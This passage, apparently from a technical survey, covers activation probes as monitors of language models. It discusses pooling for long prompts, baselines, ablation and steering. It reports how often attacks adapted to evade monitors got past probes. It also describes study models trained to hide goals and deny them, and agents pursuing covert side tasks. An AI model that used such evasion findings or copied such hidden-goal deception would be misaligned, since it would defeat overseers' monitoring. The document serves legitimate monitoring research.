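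Averaging token scores over a window makes a single stray token less likely to cause a false alarm, but a harmless passage full of alarming words can still cause one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) found that probes raised false alarms on legitimate biology discussions even when the training data included many harmless examples from the field. The paper attributes these errors to pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result.

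Their alternative averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows, so that one high window isn't enough. But neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so a single extreme token raises 16 windows at once and can still account for all eight. He and colleagues also discourage isolated spikes more directly by adding a penalty, for harmless training texts only, that grows when the scores of suspicious windows are uneven. They found that applying the penalty to harmful texts as well made detection worse, because real evidence can be spread over separate parts of a conversation.

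On conversations about chemical and biological weapons, the new method improved recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong baselines that also score text as it arrives. The advantage was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, where the method gained at most 1.1 percentage points over an earlier probe with the same windows on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates. On the same measure, it trailed the best baseline by up to 1.4 points. These conversations averaged about 300 tokens rather than 3,000, which fits the idea that pooling matters more in long texts, but their datasets also defined harm more loosely. He and colleagues suggest that both differences contributed to the smaller advantage.

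### A test on million-token prompts

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of these rules on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their cyberattack probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model and scored users' prompts, not the model's replies.

The main comparison tested whether probes trained on short prompts work on long ones. The listed training set has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns. Each probe's threshold was chosen using other short attacks and short harmless prompts. The test covered nine kinds of data. Four of them appeared in neither training nor threshold selection: long harmless prompts, long attacks, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks rewritten to evade detection.

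To make long harmless prompts, they added whole code repositories to ordinary coding requests, reaching more than 900,000 tokens on average. They built the long attacks in a similar way, placing a short harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks whose underlying requests also appeared in the training data. The remaining 436 form a fairly small set, but it tests new requests as well as greater length.

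They summarised the nine error rates in a weighted average:

weighted error = ∑ wᵢ × errorᵢ / ∑ wᵢ.

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. These weights reflect the rarity of real attacks, which means that even a low false positive rate would produce many more false alarms than true ones.

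For each design, Kramár and colleagues trained 100 probes from different random starting values and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. This selection typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points. The choice of design mattered far more, with a median weighted error of 6.4% for the mean linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

The table gives the main results. Probes have ten heads unless noted. "Multi-turn" refers to conversations about security in which any attack emerges gradually.

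| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 8.20% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 75.41% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.28% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.17% | 1.34% | 4.92% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
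| MultiMax | 7.76% | 0.4% | 3.28% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 82.14% | 0.0% | 9.84% | 20.85% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected probe) | 1.23% | 3.03% | 11.48% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Rolling attention, MultiMax in use | 1.85% | 1.73% | 11.48% | 22.01% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.06% | 19.67% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.42% | 13.11% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

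Dilution explains the results at the top of the table. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack but only 13.69% of short ones. Plain attention missed 87.88% of long attacks and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' own statement that attention raises too many alarms on long contexts.

MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged 7.76% of long harmless prompts, and doubling the number of heads raised this to 82.14%. Such false positives are expected when a probe takes the maximum over many tokens but its threshold was set on short prompts. Rolling-window probes largely avoided them. The selected one missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, and a 20-head version flagged 1.0%.

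### Training on long prompts

An attention probe that also trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks. Training can therefore make the attention weights selective enough for long texts, so the plain probe's failure was not an inherent limit of attention pooling.

Training on long examples, however, took 22 times the resources. In a model with 4,096 activation entries per token, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt occupy about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Kramár and colleagues could not fit the full dataset into their accelerators' memory and had to keep moving data in and out during training. A rolling probe gave similar results without any long training examples, so it is especially useful when developers want to try many designs or retrain often.

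They also searched for designs automatically with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and rediscovered a form of MultiMax. The final design uses both the highest and the lowest value across the tokens. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and had a weighted error of 2.53%. The probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long ones to score candidate designs, so this probe's success on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalisation than the rolling probe's.

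### Choosing a design

No design had the lowest error on every kind of data. The moving-average probe missed 5.41% of multi-turn attacks, the fewest of any classifier in the table, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. This is partly because each probe used a single threshold for all nine test sets. A probe that gives all multi-turn conversations higher scores will catch more attacks and raise more false alarms, even if it is no better at telling attacks from harmless conversations.

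Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling probe with 2.64% error over the version with 2.50% because its results varied less between training runs. In repeated resampling of the 100 runs, the chosen version had a lower weighted error than plain attention more than 99.6% of the time. The two rolling versions and the AlphaEvolve design could not be reliably ranked against each other.

In the paper's results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%) both did better than the best rolling probe (2.50%), although the paper's text claims that the probe "outperforms all LLMs". The probe did beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%).

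The order also depends on how heavily missed attacks count. The published totals match the individual error rates only if each kind of missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the totals are about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the probe and 4.1% for Pro. Under an earlier weighting that counted missed attacks less, two rolling probes had lower errors than both models. The evidence supports calling the best probes roughly comparable to these classifiers, at a small fraction of the cost, but not better than all of them.

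Designs built for long prompts may not help when the training data resembles the data the probes are used on. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probes on public datasets with no shift between training and test data, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. Plain attention performed about as well as the AlphaEvolve designs and slightly better than the rolling probes.

Learned attention doesn't always beat a simple mean. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its angular distances from 600 reference activations, so a probe can transfer between models. In tests on six models, attention pooling did consistently worse than the mean, especially on long completions. Balancing the classes and increasing the penalty on large weights narrowed the gap but did not close it. The attention probes used a single head and no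 extra network, so the result doesn't contradict the Gemini study, but it is a good reason to include the mean as a baseline.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques, including better pooling, also do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to evade a monitor. The selected rolling probe missed 42.46% of these attacks, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. One MultiMax variant missed only 3.94%, but it flagged 43.97% of long harmless prompts.

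## Checking whether a probe reads more than the text

A probe that detects deceptive replies with an AUROC of 0.95 may be responding to something the model computed about its own honesty, or to a phrase such as "don't tell the user", which a keyword filter would catch. Or the activations may not represent deception in a form that is easy to read out, and a flexible probe with plenty of examples may have learned the task by itself. The score alone can't distinguish these cases. Early work concentrated on whether the probe had learned the task by itself, while research on monitors is more concerned with whether the label could be predicted from the text alone.

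### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model that doesn't use the transformer architecture. For comparison, they built a *control task*, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and applies it wherever the word occurs. "Dog" might always count as a verb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. *Selectivity* is the gap between the two results:

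selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real tags was almost the same as the linear probe's, but it could have achieved much of that by memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

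Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer, which helps them guess the tags without any information about grammar.

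*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objected that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language involves a lot of memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about a task with random labels.

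Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if that is right, a highly selective probe may still tell a monitor no more than the text does. The probe that Kantamneni and colleagues trained to recognise ChatGPT's writing responded mostly to punctuation. Activations do encode whether a text ends in a full stop, so such a probe could be highly selective even though a one-line program could replace it.

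Monitors also need a different kind of control task, because they usually have one label per text and a probe can't learn a random label for a text that never appears again. The random labels have to be tied to something that recurs, such as the topic or the template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) ties them to position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation from that reasoning will work when researchers transplant it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often. One control gives all activations from the same position one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising positions. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on a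 Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it.

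Their *online code* does this indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels and use it to encode the next block. They retrain it on everything sent so far, encode another block, and continue until the end:

code length = t₁ log₂ K − ∑ᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

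Encoding the first 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no labels takes 100 bits. If a probe trained on those 100 assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct value of each later label, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If a probe trained on a different set of activations predicts at chance until it has been trained on 500 labels, and then also reaches 0.9, the total is 576 bits. The final probes are equally accurate, but the second needed five times as many training examples.

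Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 holds its word vectors before the model has used any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
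| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but encoding the random tags took about 75% more bits. A second method, the *variational code*, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units that save fewer bits than they add. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

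Code length also helps with the problem Alain and Bengio ran into, that probes can do well on a network with random weights. When Voita and Titov randomised everything in ELMo above the word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Neither selectivity nor code length compares the activations with the text they came from. If one conspicuous word reveals the label, a probe can learn the label from a few examples, and the code will be very short.

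### Why activations contain no extra information

A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure. Let O stand for everything the model has read, A = f(O) for the resulting activations, and Y for the property a monitor should detect. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the consequence as

I(Y; A | O) = 0.

The left side is the information that A provides about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because any rule h(A) that uses the activations can be rewritten as h(f(O)), a rule that runs the model on the text and applies the probe. A reader with unlimited computing power and the complete input therefore doesn't need the activations, even to predict what the model will do next, because they could run the model themselves.

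Pimentel and colleagues had proved a version of this for BERT, an early transformer model. They argued that probing with a perfect probe reveals something about language but nothing about the network. They also compared BERT's activations with fastText word vectors, which ignore context. BERT's activations provided more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, where context matters more, the advantage was at most 12%.

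In some of the other languages, BERT's activations were estimated to carry less information than the word vectors. That should be impossible, because the activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to finite training data, which left their probes imperfect. Every real monitor is also imperfect for this reason, which is why activations may still be useful.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of intercepted military messages. An encrypted message contains all the information about the enemy's plans that the original did, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. The paper therefore measures information relative to a limited family of readers V, such as all linear classifiers:

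usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

Here H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average −log p that a reader in V can achieve, where p is the probability the reader assigns to the correct answer given R. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for readers given no input. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words can't determine who was bitten. A language model's activations differ between the two sentences, and a linear probe may be able to read the difference. All the probe's information comes from the text, but the probe uses processing that the model has already done and the word counter can't do. A separate large language model could repeat that processing from the same sentences, but it would need much more computation than the probe.

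### Measuring what the activations add

Combining a probe with a text classifier can improve accuracy even when the probe scores lower on its own, so subtracting the classifier's score from the probe's can miss the benefit of using activations. Suppose a text classifier gets 90 of 100 requests right and a probe gets 88. If the two make different mistakes, a classifier that uses both might get 95 right.

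Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring this gain directly. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the activations A and another on the baseline alone:

conditional gain = performance(B and A) − performance(B).

In the example, the gain is 5 points instead of −2. Hewitt and colleagues used word vectors as the baseline and found that information about parts of speech lasted into deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested. For a monitor, B would be the features or score of a text classifier. There is some evidence that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison, found that probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the errors of the two were uncorrelated.

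*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language-model monitors. It compares a black-box monitor, which reads only the text, with a white-box monitor, which also has access to the model's internals through a probe's scores. Parrack and colleagues found that existing deception probes gave a weak but encouraging "boost", meaning the improvement from black box to white box. This test is more demanding than beating chance. It is also more practical, because an operator who already has a text monitor needs to know how much a probe would add.

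A probe that helps a small text classifier may add nothing to a strong language model, so a reported gain applies only to the text monitor used as the baseline. Gao calls such a gain "restricted predictive value" and distinguishes it from evidence that the activations hold privileged information or reveal a hidden intention.

### When the reader sees only part of the input

The information argument assumes that the text reader sees everything the model saw. If the reader's text omits some of that input, the activations can contain information that the reader lacks. Gao advises stating any such omission when reporting a gain.

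Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs differ only in the system prompt, so a classifier that sees only the reply can't tell the two apart. A probe can, because attention copies information from the system prompt into the reply's activations. But a text classifier that also read the system prompt could easily tell them apart too. The probe's advantage over a reply-only classifier may therefore come from instructions written in the system prompt.

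*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with text monitors on agents told to pursue a hidden side task. On one benchmark, SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor. Detecting that a side task existed would not have been enough for a high score, because the negative examples included steps the agent took before starting on it. But the text monitors could read the agent's actions but not its system prompt or reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how a text monitor with the full context would have done.

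Sometimes the missing information is in the model's weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such models can give the same denial when asked about a goal that only one of them has, so a reader can't tell from the transcript which one is lying. A probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%. It was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, not a linear probe.

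The denials in this test come from two different models, so a probe could separate them by some other difference between the models. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing true and false denials from the same model, although the questions then name different goals. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of eight models, 81% and 83% for two more, and 63% for the last. The researchers argue that the last model may not have believed it had the goal in that context.

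The researchers also tested a much simpler method. After a denial, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3% across the eight models, compared with 90.8% for the probe. So although the text could not have revealed these lies, a probe generally wasn't needed to detect them.

### Removing the evidence from the text

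Another test is to remove the words that reveal the answer and measure how much the probe's performance drops. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval found that removing textual evidence of a behaviour reduced AUROC by 10 to 30 points, depending on the setting. A probe that started at 0.90 would fall to between 0.80 and 0.60. Since guessing gives 0.50, the probe would lose between a quarter and three-quarters of its advantage over chance.

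Drops of this size are a serious problem for anyone who wants probes to catch what a text monitor would miss. Most test sets for deception and similar behaviours use instructions or pressure to produce the behaviour, and these leave traces in the text. The remaining performance may also depend on the text, because subtler cues are hard to find and remove.

The result also depends on how researchers remove the evidence from the text. If they only leave the telling tokens out of the probe's average, activations at later tokens may still contain information that attention copied from them. Deleting the words and rerunning the model avoids this, but the model may then behave differently, so the old labels may no longer apply.

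### Replacing the original computation

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) varied which run's internal states the monitor could read, while keeping the monitored model and the type of monitor the same. In their main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt includes a hint that favours one answer, and the monitor has to predict whether the model would have answered differently without it. Oldfield and colleagues kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so the final answer alone can't reveal the label.

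These monitors are adapters, small sets of additional weights spread through the model's layers, rather than linear probes. The adapter switches on only after the original conversation has ended. The monitored model then answers "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" and can draw on everything it computed during the conversation. To confirm that adapters can read internal states, the researchers added a random vector to the model's activations with either a positive or a negative sign. The adapters learned to identify the sign, although the text contained no clue to it.

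The study compares monitors that read the original run with monitors that read one of three altered versions:

- *Paraphrased:* another language model lightly rewords the input.
- *Serialized:* the exact text appears inside a single user message, with tags showing who wrote what.
- *System prompted:* the original conversation is replayed with an added instruction saying that it comes from an earlier run.

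Each monitor was trained and tested on its own version, but had to predict what happened in the original. The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs, along with two baselines. "Zero-shot" means asking the model without training an adapter. "Answer margin" is the difference between the log probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers in the original run.

| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
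|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The probe kept most of its performance without the original computation. In a second task, an agent reviewed code containing a planted instruction to accept it. Across both tasks, the original run beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014 AUROC. That is close to the variation between training runs, but the original did better on average for every model and both tasks, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

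The advantage was often larger for cases where paraphrasing the anecdote changed the model's answer without the hint. Every method did worse on these cases, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. A plausible explanation is that these were close decisions, where small changes in the computation can change the answer, so a replay in another format is less reliable. Oldfield and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

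The 0.014 AUROC difference measures the value of the original run, not the total value of adding activations to a text monitor. In the altered versions, the same model still processed nearly the same text, and the adapter still read its internal states. The results may not carry over to linear probes, which can use far less of the computation, or to behaviour that unfolds over many steps rather than in a choice between two answers. However, Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent studies in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently outperform text-only baselines.

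### A checklist of baselines

The right baselines for a probe depend on what is being claimed about it. A monitor for harmful requests that takes little compute can be useful even if it only picks up what is already in the text, as long as it compares well with text classifiers that use similar compute. Claiming that a probe detects something hidden requires much stronger baselines. All baselines should be tested on the same cases as the probe, and those that are trained should also get the same training examples. These comparisons don't show whether the model itself *uses* the information the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the activations.

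| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same probe on a model with random weights | Did training the model make the property easier to read? |
| The same probe on random labels tied to words, topics, templates or positions | Could the probe succeed by memorising or by recognising an incidental feature? |
| A simple classifier using word counts, punctuation and length | Do surface features give the answer away? |
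| A trained text classifier with a similar running cost | Is the probe a better use of the same budget? |
| A strong language model that reads the complete input, including the system prompt and any reasoning | Could a capable reader find the answer in the text? |
| The monitored model's own answer to a direct question, and its answer probabilities | Is there a simpler way to get the same information from the model? |
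| The same probe after removal of the telling text | How much of the score depends on explicit evidence? |
| The same model rereading the transcript in another format | Does the original run matter, or would a replay do? |
| A text monitor with and without the probe's score | What does the probe add to monitoring that is already in place? |

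## Testing whether the model uses the probe direction

An activation can contain information that has no effect on what the model does next. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a linear probe on BERT's final activations was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase. When they erased that information, BERT predicted words as well as before.

Researchers test whether a direction is necessary for a behaviour by removing it from activations where the behaviour is present, and whether it is sufficient by adding it where the behaviour is absent. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) uses the same two definitions but measures the effect on a probe's preference. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to measure the effect on the model's own output.

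### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used a milder test that measures how an image classifier's output would change if its activations moved slightly along a direction. To study stripes, they trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images. The unit vector v perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary is a probe direction, which they call a *concept activation vector*.

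For each zebra photograph x, they then compute the directional derivative

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [z(h + εv) − z(h)] / ε = ∇z(h)·v.

Here h is the photograph's activation and z(h) is the "zebra" score that the later layers compute from it. If the gradient ∇z(h) is (0.5, −0.2) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S(x) = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step from h towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The *TCAV score* (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S(x).

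A probe trained on any set of images yields a direction, even if the images have nothing in common. In a layer whose output feeds directly into a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so even a meaningless direction scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe, typically 500 times, against different random images and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but this test filtered it out. The test checks for consistency but doesn't measure a concept's importance, because with 500 runs an average only slightly above 0.5 can pass.

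To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs with printed captions, some of which were wrong. They then tested each network on photographs without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely tracked the networks' accuracy on this test. The method also helped explain why a network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases too severely. A sign of more advanced disease had a fairly high TCAV score for the mildest grade.

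The score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a tiny derivative counts as much as a large one. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against such tools, averages the derivatives instead. Both versions measure only the effect of very small steps along the direction, and the output may be sensitive to a direction along which real photographs hardly differ.

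### Removing one direction

Removal makes a larger change. For a direction v of length one, the projection is

h′ = h − (h·v)v.

Take h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along v is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so

h′ = (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08).

The new activation has no component along v, since 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0. A probe along v now gives every text the same score. The model continues its computation from h′, and the researcher measures how its behaviour changes.

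*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports such a test on Minerva-7B, a language model that sometimes stated falsehoods even though its activations contained the truth. A linear probe separated true from false premises with 77% accuracy. Removing the probe's direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11.

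A model may still use the information a probe reads even if removing the probe direction has little effect on its behaviour, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry, and so can the model. A large effect also doesn't prove that the direction is necessary for representing y. If later layers read only the first entry, removing it disrupts the behaviour even though the second entry still holds y.

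Jiang removed the probe's direction in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones. A refitted probe then recovered the original accuracy, for example 0.988 against 0.987. On a bracket-counting task, the same removal reduced a transformer's accuracy by almost a third but did not reduce the refitted probe's accuracy. Refitting the probe takes little computation and shows whether a removal has erased anything.

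### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Amnesic probing aims to remove a concept even when the activations encode it in several directions. Elazar and colleagues fit a linear probe, project out its directions, fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until the probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label. They then use BERT to predict words from the erased activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

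| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction, property erased | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
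| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal. Erasing part-of-speech information lowered it far more than the random control did, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. Probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, although six properties are too few to establish much.

The result for phrases applies only to this layer and this task. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and in these tests its input included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, somewhat more than removing random directions did.

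One objection to these tests is that removal also damages other information. For grammatical relations, the erasure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions was almost as harmful. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal, which under Elazar and colleagues' rule is no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

A second control for this problem is to give the erased labels back to the model and retrain its output layer. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%. (Fine-tuning the intact model with the labels also raised accuracy, by three or four points.) With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed more than intended.

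More precise removal also helps. Mean projection removes the direction between the class averages, and LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from detecting the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal hurt the model more than Elazar and colleagues' procedure did in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE did.

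Jiang controls for the damage that erasure itself causes by comparing erasures of equal size. On two state-tracking tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Erasing the whole readable subspace removed 78–98% of their advantage over chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing equally large random subspaces removed at most 3.9%. The near-zero effects of removing a single direction had therefore been badly misleading. In one run, however, the model still solved the task after 23 removals, even though a new probe performed at chance.

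None of this removes non-linear information, and many of Jiang's erasures were incomplete when he reached his limit on the number of directions. Later layers can also rebuild an erased property. When Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. Correlated properties are even harder to separate, because erasing one partly erases the others.

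### Adding a direction

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the probe direction and α sets the strength. If the behaviour appears, adding the direction is sufficient to produce it under those conditions, but the behaviour may also occur without it.

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever either of two activation entries exceeds 1. A harmless request has the activation (0, 0) and a harmful one has (2, 2). Adding (2, 0) to the harmless request's activation makes the model refuse. Setting the first entry of the harmful request's activation to 0 leaves (0, 2), and the model still refuses. A high first entry is therefore sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because the second entry can also trigger it.

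Some directions pass both tests. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports that adding one direction made a language model's replies "derail". Removing it at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't add it back, cut derailed replies from 21 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies. The direction therefore accounts for most of the behaviour, but some replies derail without it.

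### Whether the best detector also steers best

Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three of their five probe directions. They left out the two last-token probes because they steered at every token position. A steering coefficient of 1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one.

Their main measure uses the model's judgement of a transcript. They ask it whether the behaviour is present and record D, the average probability of "YES" minus that of "NO". The *normalised indirect effect* is

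(D for steered negatives − D for negatives) / (D for positives − D for negatives).

If D is −0.6 for negatives, 0.4 for positives and 0.1 for steered negatives, the effect of steering is 0.7, or 70% of the gap between negatives and positives. The table gives the directions that did best on test data that differs from the training data.

| Behaviour | Best detector | Best steering direction | Detection layer | Steering layers |
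|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average | Difference of means, average | 12 | 11–15 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, average | Difference of means, average | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | Logistic regression, attention | 19 | 6–10 |

The best detector was never the best steering direction, but only the high-stakes result is clear. In that case, at a coefficient of 2, difference of means had a steering effect of 1.34, compared with 0.32 for the logistic regression probe, which was the best detector. The deception row combines two datasets, and on one of them, AI Liar, difference of means with averaging was best at both detection and steering, though its steering effect was only 0.05. For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio never steered with the best detector. Of the three directions they tested for both detection and steering, the attention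 probe was best at both.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Bajwa and Poesio had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 24 steered replies per setting on a scale of 1 to 10. In real high-stakes conversations, difference of means at a coefficient of 2 raised the urgency rating only from 1.67 to 2.38, while coherence fell from 6.21 to 3.92. Steering for sycophancy with the same method at a coefficient of 1 raised the rating from about 1 to 9.42, even though the model's own judgement moved the wrong way. Nobody checked these ratings against human ones. All the steered examples began without the behaviour, so the study tests whether the direction is sufficient to produce it, not whether the direction is necessary.

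### Steering outside the normal range

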